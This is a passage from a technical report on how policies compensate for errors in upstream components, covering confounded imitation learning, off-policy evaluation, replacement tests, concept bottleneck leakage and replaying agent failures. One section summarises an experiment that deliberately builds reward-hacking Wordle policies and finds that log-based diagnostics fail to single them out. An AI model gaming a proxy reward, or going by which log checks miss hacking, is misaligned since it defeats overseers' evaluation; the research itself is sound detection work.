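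De Haan and colleagues resolve the confusion by intervening. If a state has n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of variables that cause the expert's actions. They train one network that can act on any of these sets, with the other variables masked out. Then they find the right set either by asking the expert what to do in the situations where the masked policies disagree most, or by letting the masked policies act and comparing their total rewards.

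On the two control tasks, letting the policies act for only tens of trial runs identified the true causes and brought rewards close to those of policies trained without the misleading input. On Pong and one other Atari game, rewards matched those of policies trained without the misleading input when both used the same compressed images. Asking the expert worked on the control tasks but not on the Atari games, possibly because agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of how well a policy scores.

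These tests were fairly artificial. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that the misleading variable was deliberately added to simplified environments, and addresses the common case in which the misleading variable is known to be the previous action. De Haan and colleagues' method also needs each variable to stand for one thing. When they scrambled the inputs of one control task so that every variable mixed causes with irrelevant information, rewards fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

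An easier intervention, sometimes available, is to change only the state in which each demonstration starts. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) do this in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their procedure never masks a variable that influences the expert, and they demonstrate it on two simple control systems.

### Logs of a policy that saw something else

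Logs can also mislead by leaving out what the policy saw. *Complementing a Policy with a Different Observation Space* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that tries to improve on an existing policy but has different observations. In its example, a doctor prescribes an antibiotic after seeing inflamed tonsils. In the numerical data available to a program, patients who take the antibiotic always recover. The program infers that the drug is good for everyone, because the data don't show how the doctor chose the patients.

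They give a similar example about cancer treatment. Chemotherapy is worth 1 to a patient with cancer and 0 to a patient without it, while no chemotherapy is worth 0 and 0.5 respectively. Suppose 20% of patients have cancer and the doctor, who sees the diagnosis, chooses wrongly 10% of the time. The doctor's decisions are worth an average of 0.54 per patient. If nobody could see the diagnosis, treating everyone would be worth 0.2 per patient and treating no one would be worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. In the doctor's logs, however, chemotherapy looks better. Among patients who received it, 18 in every 26 had cancer, so the average outcome is 0.69. Among the rest, 72 in every 74 did not have cancer, so the average outcome is 0.49. A learner that relied on these averages would give everyone chemotherapy and get half the value of treating no one.

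More logs of the same kind would only make the wrong averages more precise. If the training data include what the doctor saw, Swamy and colleagues can correct them with a standard formula from causal inference, the backdoor adjustment. Let o₁ be the doctor's observation, o₂ the learner's, a the action and Q the outcome. The value of taking action a is then

Σ P(o₁ | o₂) · E[Q | a, o₁, o₂],

summed over the possible values of o₁. This averages the outcomes using how common each diagnosis is among all patients, not just among those the doctor treated. For chemotherapy it gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, the right answer. If the doctor's observations are missing altogether, the learner can sometimes use earlier and later actions or observations as substitutes, under stronger assumptions. The paper proves these results but doesn't test the methods in experiments.

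The braking robot may see the camera image as well as the depth reading. If the logs keep only the reading, the investigator can't see the other features of the scene that affect its braking. A robot that brakes early near glass could then look as if it were correcting for errors in the depth estimate. Logging every input the policy receives is an easy precaution.

A small experiment can be more informative than a large log. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, consider users who choose between language models and rate the results. Someone who likes concise writing may pick a model known for it and also rate that model more highly, so the average ratings don't show how good each model would be for everyone. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that a randomised experiment, together with a simulator that reruns each model on stored prompts, is enough to identify the models' values.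 The log only makes the estimates more precise. Their proof covers single exchanges. In longer interactions, the user's hidden traits influence what the model produces, so the theorem wouldn't apply directly to a robot whose every action changes its next reading.

### Looking for reward hacking in Wordle logs

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tests whether the logs of a trustworthy policy can show that a new policy has learned to exploit a proxy reward. The proxy reward, a measurable score that training uses in place of the real goal, is the flawed upstream component here.

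The experiment used Wordle, a game in which the player has six guesses to find a secret word. After each guess, a green tile marks a correct letter in the right place and a yellow tile marks a correct letter in the wrong place. A small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, played the game with a list of only 156 words, which let the experimenter compute the exact probability of every guess. The real goal was a graded score that rewarded solving the game quickly. The main proxy rewarded yellow tiles more than green ones. This proxy was flawed but plausible, because a competent policy scored 1.72 times as much on it as random guessing, and the proxy's correlation with the graded score was 0.67.

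The post counts a policy as a hacker if its proxy score rises and its graded score falls relative to a common starting model. Seven attempts to produce one by reinforcement learning failed. The experimenter tried three proxies, then totalled the proxy over all turns so that longer games scored higher, and finally removed the penalty that kept the policy close to its starting point. Some of these runs produced better Wordle players instead. At first the exploit was worth only 0.03 or 0.04 points, which is probably too little to outweigh good play. In the sixth attempt it was worth about 1.2 points, and the average game lengthened to the full six turns during training but fell back to 3.75 by the end.

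The experimenter therefore built hackers by distillation, which means training the model to copy a teacher, in this case a script that chose words for their expected proxy score. Four of the resulting policies met the definition of a hacker. The subtlest copied a teacher that collected yellow tiles for the first four or five turns and then tried to solve the game. Judged only by the share of games solved, this policy was an improvement, at 64.5% compared with 53.0% for the starting model. But it took longer to solve them, and its graded score fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

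To judge these policies from logs, the post used off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would score from games that another policy played. Here the trustworthy policy played 2,000 games, choosing at random 15% of the time so that every word had some chance of appearing. Each game gets a weight,

w = ∏ P_new(guess) / P_log(guess),

the product over all turns of the new policy's probability of making the logged guess divided by the logging policy's. Games that the new policy would have been likely to play count for more. The estimate is the weighted average of the scores.

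This works badly when the two policies differ too much. Suppose the new policy chooses a certain word 90% of the time and the logging policy chooses it only by random exploration, with a probability of about 0.15/156, or 0.001. A logged game that happens to contain the word gets its weight multiplied by more than 900, while the many games without it get weights close to zero. The estimate then rests on a handful of games. The effective sample size measures this. As a share of the n logged games, it is usually

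ESS = (Σw)² / (n · Σw²),

which equals 1 if all the weights are equal and 1/n if a single game has all the weight. The post treated estimates with an ESS below 0.05 as unreliable. It also recorded how often each new policy chose words that the logging policy would pick only by random exploration.

| New policy | True proxy score | Estimate from logs | ESS | Choices the logging policy makes only at random |
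| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign variant of the logging policy | 0.385–0.401 | 0.397–0.413 | 0.64 | 5% |
| Trained on the flawed proxy without becoming a hacker | 0.382 | 0.396 | 0.48 | 2% |
| Worse on both scores | 0.355 | 0.365 | 0.12 | 12% |
| Benign improver | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.03 | 1% |
| Hacker, lightly trained | 0.443 | 0.321 | 0.00 | 16% |
| Hacker that solves more games | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0.00 | 15% |
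| Hacker, heavily trained | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.00 | 15% |

A low ESS is not a reliable sign of hacking. All three hackers that the post evaluated this way had an ESS of 0.00, but the best benign policy, which had learned to play much better than the logging policy, also fell below the threshold, at 0.03. A low ESS shows that a policy has moved away from the logged behaviour, which can happen because the policy has improved. It also doesn't show that the estimate is wrong, since the estimates for the benign improver and the heavily trained hacker matched their true scores.

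The post then compared the subtlest hacker with a benign policy whose weights varied about as much, to check whether any diagnostic detected more than distance. It tried six, including the ESS, the largest weight and the share of the total weight held by the top 1% of games. Four of them separated the two policies in the direction expected for the hacker. To count as specific to hacking, a diagnostic also had to track the gap between the estimated proxy and graded scores clearly more closely than it tracked the variance of the weights. None of the six did. The ESS came nearest, with an absolute correlation of 0.44 against the required 0.50. This test was shaky because the hacker's estimated gap depended on the same weights that had made its other estimates unreliable.

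The last column of the table looks more promising, since the hackers chose unfamiliar words more often than the benign policies did. The post suggests using it to decide which policies to test first. But another of its results indicates that a policy can choose unfamiliar words without any loss on the real goal. One further policy had been labelled a hacker until the experimenter noticed that different policies had been playing different secret words. With the words matched, two repeats of its training changed the graded score by only −0.002 and +0.002, so the post withdrew the label. Yet this policy also had an ESS of 0.00, and 12% of its choices were unfamiliar.

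The study, a forum post, used one small model, one logging policy and a single random seed for the evaluations from logs. All of its hacking policies copied scripted teachers that exploited the same proxy, so their tendency to choose unfamiliar words may come from the script. A policy that learned to hack by itself, using words the logging policy also tended to choose, might look quite different in the logs. In every case, the experimenter identified the hacking policies by having them play the game and measuring the graded score directly.

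## What does correcting or replacing the upstream component show?

When logs aren't enough to tell whether a policy is compensating for an error, an engineer can sometimes find out by experiment. In the replacement test, the engineer replaces the upstream component with a more accurate one and observes what the policy does.

### Two estimators and two policies

The full test needs two versions of the component and two policies, one trained with each version. In the braking example, the original depth estimator underestimates distance by 20%, the repaired one is accurate, and training penalises both policies for braking at a true distance other than 10 m. The table gives the true distance at which the robot brakes with each combination of policy and estimator.

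| Estimator in use | Policy trained with the original estimator (brakes at a reading of 8) | Policy trained with the repaired estimator (brakes at a reading of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 10 m | 12.5 m |
| Repaired | 8 m | 10 m |

The two original parts together give 10 m, as the tape measure already showed. The new policy with the original estimator gives 12.5 m, which shows the effect of the estimator's error when the policy doesn't compensate for it. The original policy with the new estimator gives 8 m because the policy still compensates for an error that is gone. The two new parts together give 10 m, which shows that the repair removed nothing the task requires and that training still leads to 10 m.

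Braking at 8 m with the repaired estimator would be ambiguous on its own. The transplanted robot, which learned to brake at 8 m with an accurate estimator, also brakes at 10 m with the estimator that reads short and at 8 m with the repaired one. But if engineers repeat its original training with the repaired estimator, the new policy brakes at 8 m, not 10 m.

Any policy that uses its readings will behave differently after a repair, so a change in behaviour shows only that the policy uses them. The evidence for compensation is that the same repair increases the old policy's miss from 0 to 2 m and reduces the new policy's miss from 2.5 m to 0.

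If the old policy still works after the upstream component is repaired, it may still be compensating for errors. The self-checking robot works out its depth estimator's error as it drives and corrects for it, so it brakes at 10 m with either estimator. A robot that ignores the depth estimator and brakes using another sensor also brakes at 10 m with either one.

Retraining with several different estimators shows whether the policy would have learned the behaviour without the error. Suppose the estimators report 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 times the true distance. If training rewards braking at a true distance of 10 m, the policies learn to brake at readings of 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 m. The transplanted robot's training, which rewards braking at 8 m, would give 5.6, 6.4, 7.2, 8 and 8.8 m. If every policy learns to brake at a reading of 8 m, the estimator's error didn't produce that threshold. The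 training score may depend on the reading itself, for example.

A repaired estimator usually differs from the old one in noise and delay as well as in scale, and any of these could change what a policy learns. Using a graded series of estimators that differ only in scale avoids this problem. The estimator that reads 10% long is useful because the policy has to correct in the opposite direction. Training results also vary by chance, so each estimator needs several runs. These results describe the training procedure and are only indirect evidence about the robot already in the warehouse. Without retraining, only the old policy's two results, 10 m and 8 m, are available.

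### Why a drop after repair isn't proof

A policy can get worse after a repair simply because the new readings are unfamiliar. The braking robot example doesn't show this problem because its input is a single number, and the robot has received readings of 10 many times. A real policy may receive a camera image and a depth map with thousands of values. The repaired estimator might produce sharper edges than any in the policy's earlier inputs, or give a reading of 10 m for an image that used to come with a reading of 8 m. A network can respond erratically to such inputs even if it never learned to correct errors.

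If the policy was compensating for an upstream error, correcting that error should make the policy fail in a predictable direction and by a predictable amount. For example, a policy that learned to allow for distance readings 20% too short should brake too late after the repair, at 80% of the correct distance. Unfamiliar inputs might also cause late braking, but there is no reason to expect them to produce that particular error.

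One control is to change the readings by as much as the repair does without changing their accuracy. Suppose that for a wall 10 m away, the original estimator's pixel readings scatter around 8 m and the repair raises each by 2 m. A second estimator's readings might also scatter around 8 m but have their errors on different pixels, so they could differ from the original's by 2 m on a typical pixel and be equally accurate overall. If the robot brakes 10 m from the wall with the second estimator and 8 m from it with the repaired one, a general sensitivity to new readings doesn't explain the late braking. If it drives erratically with both, the drop in performance after the repair is little evidence of compensation.

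Two changes of the same size may move a network's inputs different distances from its training data. A second control therefore restores the old error by multiplying the repaired estimator's readings by 0.8. If the robot brakes at 10 m again, the change in scale caused the failure, rather than sharper edges or other side effects of the repair.

The comparison also needs a baseline for the effect of randomness in training. An update to a model is backward compatible if the systems that rely on the model keep working. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* reports that updates can break compatibility even when the data haven't changed, because training is partly random, and that training on large, noisy datasets often reduced compatibility while raising accuracy. A sensible baseline is to retrain the original estimator on the same data with a different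 random seed. If this hurts the policy as much as the repair does, the repair's greater accuracy doesn't explain the harm.

### Losses that survive retraining

A system can also get worse after a repair even when engineers retrain everything downstream. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call this a self-defeating improvement. They explain it by splitting the downstream model's loss into three parts. Write L(w, v) for the average loss of a downstream model w that receives its input from the upstream model v, and L* for the lowest loss any system could achieve. Let w† be the best conceivable downstream model for v's outputs, and w_H the best one that the chosen type of network can represent. Then

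L(w, v) − L* = [L(w†, v) − L*] + [L(w_H, v) − L(w†, v)] + [L(w, v) − L(w_H, v)].

The first bracket is the upstream error, the loss that remains because v's outputs lack information the task requires. It can rise when v improves on cases that don't matter to the downstream task. For example, an image model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may start to represent all dogs alike, so that a downstream model can no longer use its outputs to identify breeds.

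The second bracketed term is the approximation error. In one illustration, an upstream model places points on a plane and a downstream model separates two classes with a straight line. The improved upstream model puts the points closer to their true positions, but the boundary between the classes is then curved, so the best straight line does worse than before.

The last bracket is the estimation error, which comes from training on limited data. Wu and colleagues illustrate it with a curved classifier trained on six examples. After the upstream model improves, the ideal curve is more complicated, and six examples are too few to find it.

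Stale compensation would also belong in the last bracket. If engineers keep the old policy after repairing the upstream component, the policy still compensates for the old component's errors and is far from the best one available for the new component. Successful retraining removes that mismatch, so any loss that remains afterward must have another cause.

When a model depends on two upstream components, their errors may cancel. Suppose a forklift needs the total height of a pallet and the box on it, and a separate network measures each. If both networks place the boundary between pallet and box too high by an amount e, which varies from load to load, the pallet measurement is e too tall and the box measurement is e too short, so their sum is correct. If engineers then correct only the pallet network, the total is e too short, and retraining the downstream model can't fully fix this because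 e can't be determined from the two new measurements. Wu and colleagues give an example in which a downstream model saw only the yes-or-no outputs of two classifiers whose errors cancelled. Its predictions were perfect until one classifier became error-free, and retraining didn't restore its performance. They also describe how improving one component can make its outputs match the other's, so the downstream model loses the information it got from their differences.

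Wu and colleagues ran their main experiment on KITTI, a benchmark of driving scenes. A stereo camera takes two pictures side by side, and a network estimates disparity, the distance by which each point shifts between them. Depth is a constant divided by disparity, so nearby objects have large disparities, and a small disparity error causes a depth error about 16 times as large at 40 m as at 10 m. They trained the baseline network to minimise depth errors, which made it concentrate on distant points. They trained the "improved" network to minimise disparity errors, the measure they used to grade both networks. Its average disparity error was 1.21, compared with 1.28 for the baseline. It was more accurate than the baseline within 20 m and less accurate beyond.

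They then trained two kinds of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, to find cars and pedestrians from each network's output. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding real objects and penalises false detections. The last column shows the scores with true disparities.

| Detector and task | Baseline network | Improved network | True disparities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
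| Point-RCNN, cars | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Frustum PointNet, cars | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Point-RCNN, pedestrians | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Frustum PointNet, pedestrians | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |
| Point-RCNN, trained only on nearby pedestrians | 30.53 | 34.20 | 55.19 |
| Frustum PointNet, trained only on nearby pedestrians | 44.10 | 46.14 | 62.16 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the drop in car detection to upstream error, because most of the cars were relatively far away, where the improved network was worse. The same explanation can't account for the drop in pedestrian detection, because the evaluation counted only pedestrians within 20 m, where the improved network was better. They suggest that distant pedestrians had become noisier in the training data, which made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. To test this, they trained the detectors without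 pedestrians beyond 20 m. The improved network then gave better results than the baseline with both detectors.

The reversal for Point-RCNN is not entirely clear-cut. Removing distant pedestrians raised its score with the improved network from 27.64 to 34.20, as the explanation predicts, but lowered its score with the baseline from 34.42 to 30.53. The best scores with the two networks are therefore about the same. Wu and colleagues give single scores without error bars, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences, including the drop of about one point for cars.

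Every detector scored much higher with true disparities, so the detectors could make good use of accurate input. The upstream change had improved average accuracy but reduced it where detection depended on it. Average upstream accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a component is better for a particular policy.

Wu and colleagues retrained every detector, so they never tested an old detector with the repaired component, the condition that gave the robot's 8 m. Sculley and colleagues describe improvement deadlocks in systems that nobody has retrained. Separating the two problems requires measuring the loss both before and after retraining. Stale compensation can explain only the part of the loss that retraining recovers. Unfamiliar readings can also explain that part, because retraining makes them familiar, so the controls for unfamiliarity are still necessary.

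### Repairing outputs by hand

Engineers can run part of the replacement test before they have a better component, if people can supply the correct outputs. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues did this in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017) with a system that writes captions for photographs. A visual detector lists words for what it sees. A language model, which does not receive the image, turns the words into 500 candidate captions, and a reranker picks the one that best fits the image. Paid online workers corrected the detector's word lists, removed nonsensical or ungrammatical captions, and chose the best of the reranker's top ten. The researchers fed each correction back into the unchanged system and asked workers to rate the new caption.

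On 1,000 images, workers judged 57.8% of the original captions satisfactory.

| Repaired component | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All of them | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had expected the detector to offer the largest gain. The reranker has an advantage in this comparison because it comes last, so a correction there goes straight into the final caption. But it can only choose from the ten captions it receives, and for 19.2% of the images, most workers found none of them suitable.

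Some repairs made captions worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed "computer" from the list, the language model produced a caption about a person, because it gave too low a probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses. Correcting only the detector's activity words lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%.

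Nushi and colleagues note that such reversals can occur when engineers have tuned a component to suppress the errors of an earlier one, which is compensation. Their own cases seem to have a different cause. Even with correct words, the language model couldn't write a sensible caption for an unusual scene and produced phrases such as "a woman holding an office". Nothing indicates that it had learned to correct the detector's errors. Testing this would require retraining it on corrected word lists and checking whether the bad captions disappeared.

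The averages also hide these interactions. On individual images, a correct word list could spoil a good caption, but the separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from repairing everything, so the components look almost independent. A replacement test should therefore report how many cases get worse as well as the average change.

### Predictors trained on true and on predicted concepts

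A version of the full two-by-two test is easy to run on concept bottleneck models. These models first predict human-named concepts, such as "bone spur" or "red wing", and then predict the final answer from those concepts alone. The training data contain the true value of every concept, so a researcher can train the final predictor on either true or predicted concepts and then test it on either kind.

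*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways to train a model that predicts concepts and then uses them to predict a final answer. In an independent model, the final predictor learns from the true concepts. In a sequential model, it learns from the outputs of a trained concept network, including its errors. In a joint model, both parts train together, so the predicted concepts can shift to improve the final answer. One task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists had assessed.

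With predicted concepts, the typical error was 0.418 for the sequential model and 0.435 for the independent one. When Koh and colleagues replaced all ten predicted concepts with true ones, the independent model did best. As in the braking table, each predictor does relatively better with the kind of input it was trained on. They attribute this to the difference between the distributions of true and predicted concepts.

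The effect was small, however. The independent model's error varied between training runs by about ±0.024, which is more than the gap between the independent and sequential models. On the other task, identifying 200 bird species, the two models were equally accurate when they used predicted concepts. Correcting the concepts also helped the sequential models overall. Replacing two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. If a sequential predictor had learned to compensate for the concept network's errors, it gained more from the corrected concepts than it lost by compensating for errors that were no longer there.

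One joint model performed slightly worse when the true concepts replaced its predicted ones. Its training gave little weight to predicting the concepts correctly, so its "bone spur" value didn't quite match what a radiologist means by the term. The predictor had learned to use that value and couldn't use the radiologist's answer as well.

The results also depend on how a correction is inserted. In the bird task, the sequential and joint predictors received raw scores instead of yes-or-no values, so the researchers represented "yes" by a high score from the training data and "no" by a low one. When they trained a joint model that used probabilities instead, corrections worked better, though the model's error before any correction rose from 0.199 to 0.224. Poor results after a correction may therefore come from the way it was inserted. On the X-rays, corrections helped less when the final predictor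 was a single linear layer, and Koh and colleagues couldn't explain why. This happened even in the independent model, which had trained on true concepts.

### When the error carries information

A predicted concept can be more useful than the true one. Suppose two species have equally red wings, but the concept network gives "red wing" a score of 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other because it has also noticed their beaks. The difference is an error about the wing, but it helps to identify the species. Researchers on concept models call this leakage, and in this report's terms it is an informative error. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as

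Λ = max(accuracy with predicted concepts − best possible accuracy with true concepts, 0).

If a model is more accurate than any predictor could be using only the true concepts, its predicted concepts must contain extra information, known as leakage. This measure doesn't apply to models that are meant to receive information from the image by a second route. It can also miss leakage in a model that is too inaccurate for other reasons to exceed that limit.

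Correcting a leaky concept removes the extra information it carried, so accuracy may fall even if the predictor had never compensated for a mistake. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this to test whether a model relies on the intended meanings of its concepts. Its proposed model, trained with a penalty on leakage, improved when true concepts replaced the predicted ones, while an earlier model, CT-CBM, got worse. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) also penalises extra information in the concepts and reports that accuracy rose steadily as each group of concepts was corrected.

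Correcting a concept can either help or harm a model with leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that a model can keep extra information and still benefit from corrections if the information about each concept stays in the part of the network that a correction overwrites. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that this condition isn't enough. They study models with a free channel beside the named concepts, which carries whatever else the final predictor needs. Even when the condition holds and the free channel carries almost everything the concepts lack, correcting a concept can increase the loss by any amount.

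In the braking example, suppose the network's distance concept reads 8 m when the wall is 10 m away, and the free channel has learned to supply the missing 2 m. If someone corrects the concept to 10 m and leaves the free channel alone, the network acts as if the wall were 12 m away.

Verghese and colleagues also tested what happens when people correct only some of the concepts, as they usually would in practice. They used the same bird photographs as Koh and colleagues, with 80 sets of 50 concepts, and tried 512 random orders of correction for each model. Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average loss by 0.0198. When the predictor was trained to do well on fully corrected concepts, correcting them all instead reduced the loss by 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the correction orders, the model still did worse at some point than it did with no corrections.

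An extra training penalty, applied whenever correcting one more concept raised the loss, reduced that share to 51.4%. Accuracy before correction stayed at about 78% in every version. The 91.2% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts even slight increases in loss. The largest increase in each correction order averaged 0.0054 before the extra penalty and 0.0004 after it.

The paper offers two explanations for the harm. The predictor may have learned to rely on a relation between the concepts and the free channel that includes the concepts' errors. Or a partial correction may produce a combination the predictor has never seen, such as a bird whose wings are both entirely red and entirely black. The experiments don't distinguish between the two. In other systems, harm from repairing one of several outputs is therefore weaker evidence of compensation than harm from repairing them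 all, because a partial repair is especially likely to create unfamiliar combinations.

### Replaying the failures of language-model agents

A language-model agent calls tools, such as a database search or a refund system, and follows written instructions. When it fails, the fault may lie in the model, the instructions or a tool. Training the model on every failure could teach it to compensate for a broken tool, and this compensation would become a new problem once someone repaired the tool.

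*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system for food delivery that tries to isolate the cause of each confirmed failure. The company's own model handles part of the live traffic, and an external model checks its conversations for failures. When a failure is confirmed, the external model gathers the conversation, the tool results, the instructions then in force and any recent changes to them. Where feasible, the system then replays the case while varying the model, the instructions and the tool's specification independently. If a failure disappears when only the tool changes, for example, the tool is the likely cause. If the system can't isolate a single cause, it records several or none.

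Only failures attributed to the company's model become training data. If a tool failed first, the case goes to the engineers for repair even if the model also made mistakes later, because those later decisions were based on corrupted information. If the model erred first, the system cuts the conversation off at that decision, and the external model writes a correction that may use only information available at the time. The company's model then makes the decision again without seeing the correction. Training moves its output towards that of a frozen copy that sees both the diagnosis and the correction.

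Over five rounds of training, the share of test conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The share was 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the commercial model the system was meant to replace. These results are for the whole system, and the component experiments compared ways of learning from the corrections, so neither shows how often the attributions were right or how much the replays contributed.

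The procedure also replays only failed conversations, so it misses cases where the model has already learned to work around a tool's fault and succeeds. This dependence on the fault would show up only after someone repaired the tool and the model began to fail. Replaying the same conversation with the old version of the tool would then be a replacement test in reverse.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to measure how well models diagnose an agent's failure. Their agents process refunds, recalls and stock corrections in a simulated online shop. A diagnosing model reads the record of a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the shop to its exact state before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the same agent continue by itself, five times in all. It also restores the same state and repeats the agent's original action five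 times, as a placebo. The score is

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action.

The benchmark keeps the agent, its instructions and its tools the same throughout, so it tests whether an action was decisive but can't show which component was at fault.

Every run in the test came from a task that the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts. Yet in the placebo condition, where the software restarted runs at random steps and repeated the original action, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, a useless diagnosis could have appeared to cause those successes. A replacement test on any policy that behaves randomly needs a similar control, which is to reinstall the original component by the same procedure and measure how much the results change.

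Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair of the 13 models tested on 62 failures, at 51.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is little evidence that one model repairs failures better than another. There were 5 failures that no model repaired.

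Most earlier benchmarks instead compare a model's diagnosis with a label, usually a person's judgement of which step caused the failure. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis by Naagarajan and Streif, who found that always naming the last step matched 67–96% of the labels on existing benchmarks. A model could therefore score well without understanding any failure. This shortcut did poorly under replay, where GPT-6.1 Sol achieved a causal repair of 45.2 points when it could choose any step, but only 28.1 when it had to choose the last.

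Scoring against labels can also count a good diagnosis as wrong. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step might rescue the run, but only one would match the label. When Canale and Soulis instead scored the models by how often they chose the step that most other models chose, GPT-6 Astra moved from eighth place to first. The correlation between this ranking and the label-based one was only 0.43.

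The same example shows that a successful repair doesn't identify the original cause. Correcting the amount at step 40 works even though the problem began at step 5. Similarly, a robot whose estimator reads short brakes correctly if someone adjusts its threshold. Canale and Soulis accept this limit and recommend adding labels when the aim is to explain why agents fail. Their evidence comes from one simulated shop, and 41 of the 62 failures came from a single small model.

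## What does shifting the readings show about how far the policy trusts them?

A replacement test needs a better component, which engineers often don't have, but adding a known error to the readings takes only a line of code. If a small shift in the readings changes the policy's actions a lot, the policy relies heavily on those readings. If the actions hardly change, the policy either gets its information elsewhere or ignores the quantity.

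### Moving the reading and moving the world

In a conflict test, the true state and the reading require different actions. An engineer first shifts the reading while the world stays the same, then shifts the world by the same amount and lets the reading follow accurately. The engineer then compares the policy's two responses.

Suppose a warehouse robot has a camera and an accurate depth estimator, and slows down gradually as it approaches a wall. When the wall is 16 m away instead of 15 m, the robot drives 0.2 m/s faster. When the wall stays at 15 m and an engineer adds 1 m to the estimator's reading, the robot drives only 0.05 m/s faster. About a quarter of its response to distance therefore comes through the reading, and the rest comes through other inputs, such as how large the wall looks in the camera image. A robot that received only the reading would speed up by 0.2 m/s both times,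 because its inputs would be identical. If the estimator read 20% short, moving the wall by 1 m would change the reading by 0.8 m, so the engineer would need to add 0.8 m for a fair comparison.

Shifting the readings measures how much weight a policy gives them, but it can't show whether the policy learned to correct a steady error. If someone adds 1 m to every reading, the bare-threshold robot and the transplanted robot both brake at a true distance of 8.75 m, although only the bare-threshold robot learned its threshold from the estimator's error.

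The result also depends on the kind of shift. If an engineer increases every reading by 10%, the self-checking robot detects the error by comparing the changes between readings with the distance its wheels have travelled, and corrects for it. Adding 1 m to every reading leaves those changes the same, so the robot detects nothing and brakes at 8.75 m like the others. Someone who tried only the constant offset would wrongly conclude that the robot never checks its estimator.

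### Measuring sensitivity

A policy's sensitivity is the change in its action per unit change in the reading. If a(Y) is the action at a reading Y and h is a small shift, then

sensitivity ≈ [a(Y + h) − a(Y − h)] / 2h,

with every other input held fixed.

A robot that speeds up by only 0.1 m/s per metre of reading may be discounting each change by half, or it may be using the full change and responding gently. The same ambiguity makes it hard to tell a correction from a response in logs. Training a second policy in the same way, but on perfect readings, can resolve it. The second policy's sensitivity shows how strongly the task calls for a response to a trustworthy reading, so dividing the first policy's sensitivity by it shows how much the first policy discounts its readings.

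Malili measured this ratio for simulated robot arms trained on noisy object positions. The experiments used two tasks from the robomimic collection, each with 200 recorded human demonstrations. In Square the arm assembles a nut, and in Can it picks up and places a can. Malili added independent, bell-shaped noise to the object's position in every training frame, usually with a standard deviation of 6, 12 or 24 mm, and left the demonstrated actions unchanged.

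Two kinds of network learned each task. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of movements. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain feed-forward network that outputs the whole sequence in one pass.

To measure sensitivity, Malili took recorded states from 40 demonstrations, at five moments between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the start, before the arm had grasped anything. The test shifted the object's reported position by 5 mm in each direction. The input contains both the object's absolute position and its position relative to the gripper, so both had to be shifted together. Since a diffusion policy's actions are partly random, Malili averaged eight samples and used the same random numbers for both shifts. The test left out states where the clean policy was already moving almost as fast as it could, because an action at its limit can't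 respond to the shift.

Position and movement each have several components, so each state gives a table of sensitivities J, one for each pair of components. Malili combined them as

α = Σ J_noisy · J_clean / Σ J_clean²,

where J_noisy belongs to the policy trained on noisy readings and J_clean to the one trained on perfect readings. If every sensitivity of the noisy policy is a quarter of the clean policy's, α is 0.25. States where the clean policy responds strongly count for more, so the result doesn't depend on dividing by numbers close to zero.

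### Deriving the discount

On Square, the policies trained with 12 mm of noise had an α of only 0.23. Malili attributes this to a "proprioceptive anchor", the information that the arm's own state gives about the object.

The formula for α gives the best weight for combining the anchor m, whose error has variance V, with a reading whose noise has variance s². If the policy estimates the object's position as m + k(Y − m), its error is

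(1 − k)(m − W) + k · noise.

The two parts are independent, so the mean squared error is

(1 − k)²V + k²s².

Its derivative with respect to k is zero when k = V / (V + s²), which is α. If the task requires G units of movement per millimetre of object position, the policy's sensitivity to the reading is Gα. For a policy trained on perfect readings, s = 0 and the sensitivity is G, so the ratio of the first sensitivity to the second is α.

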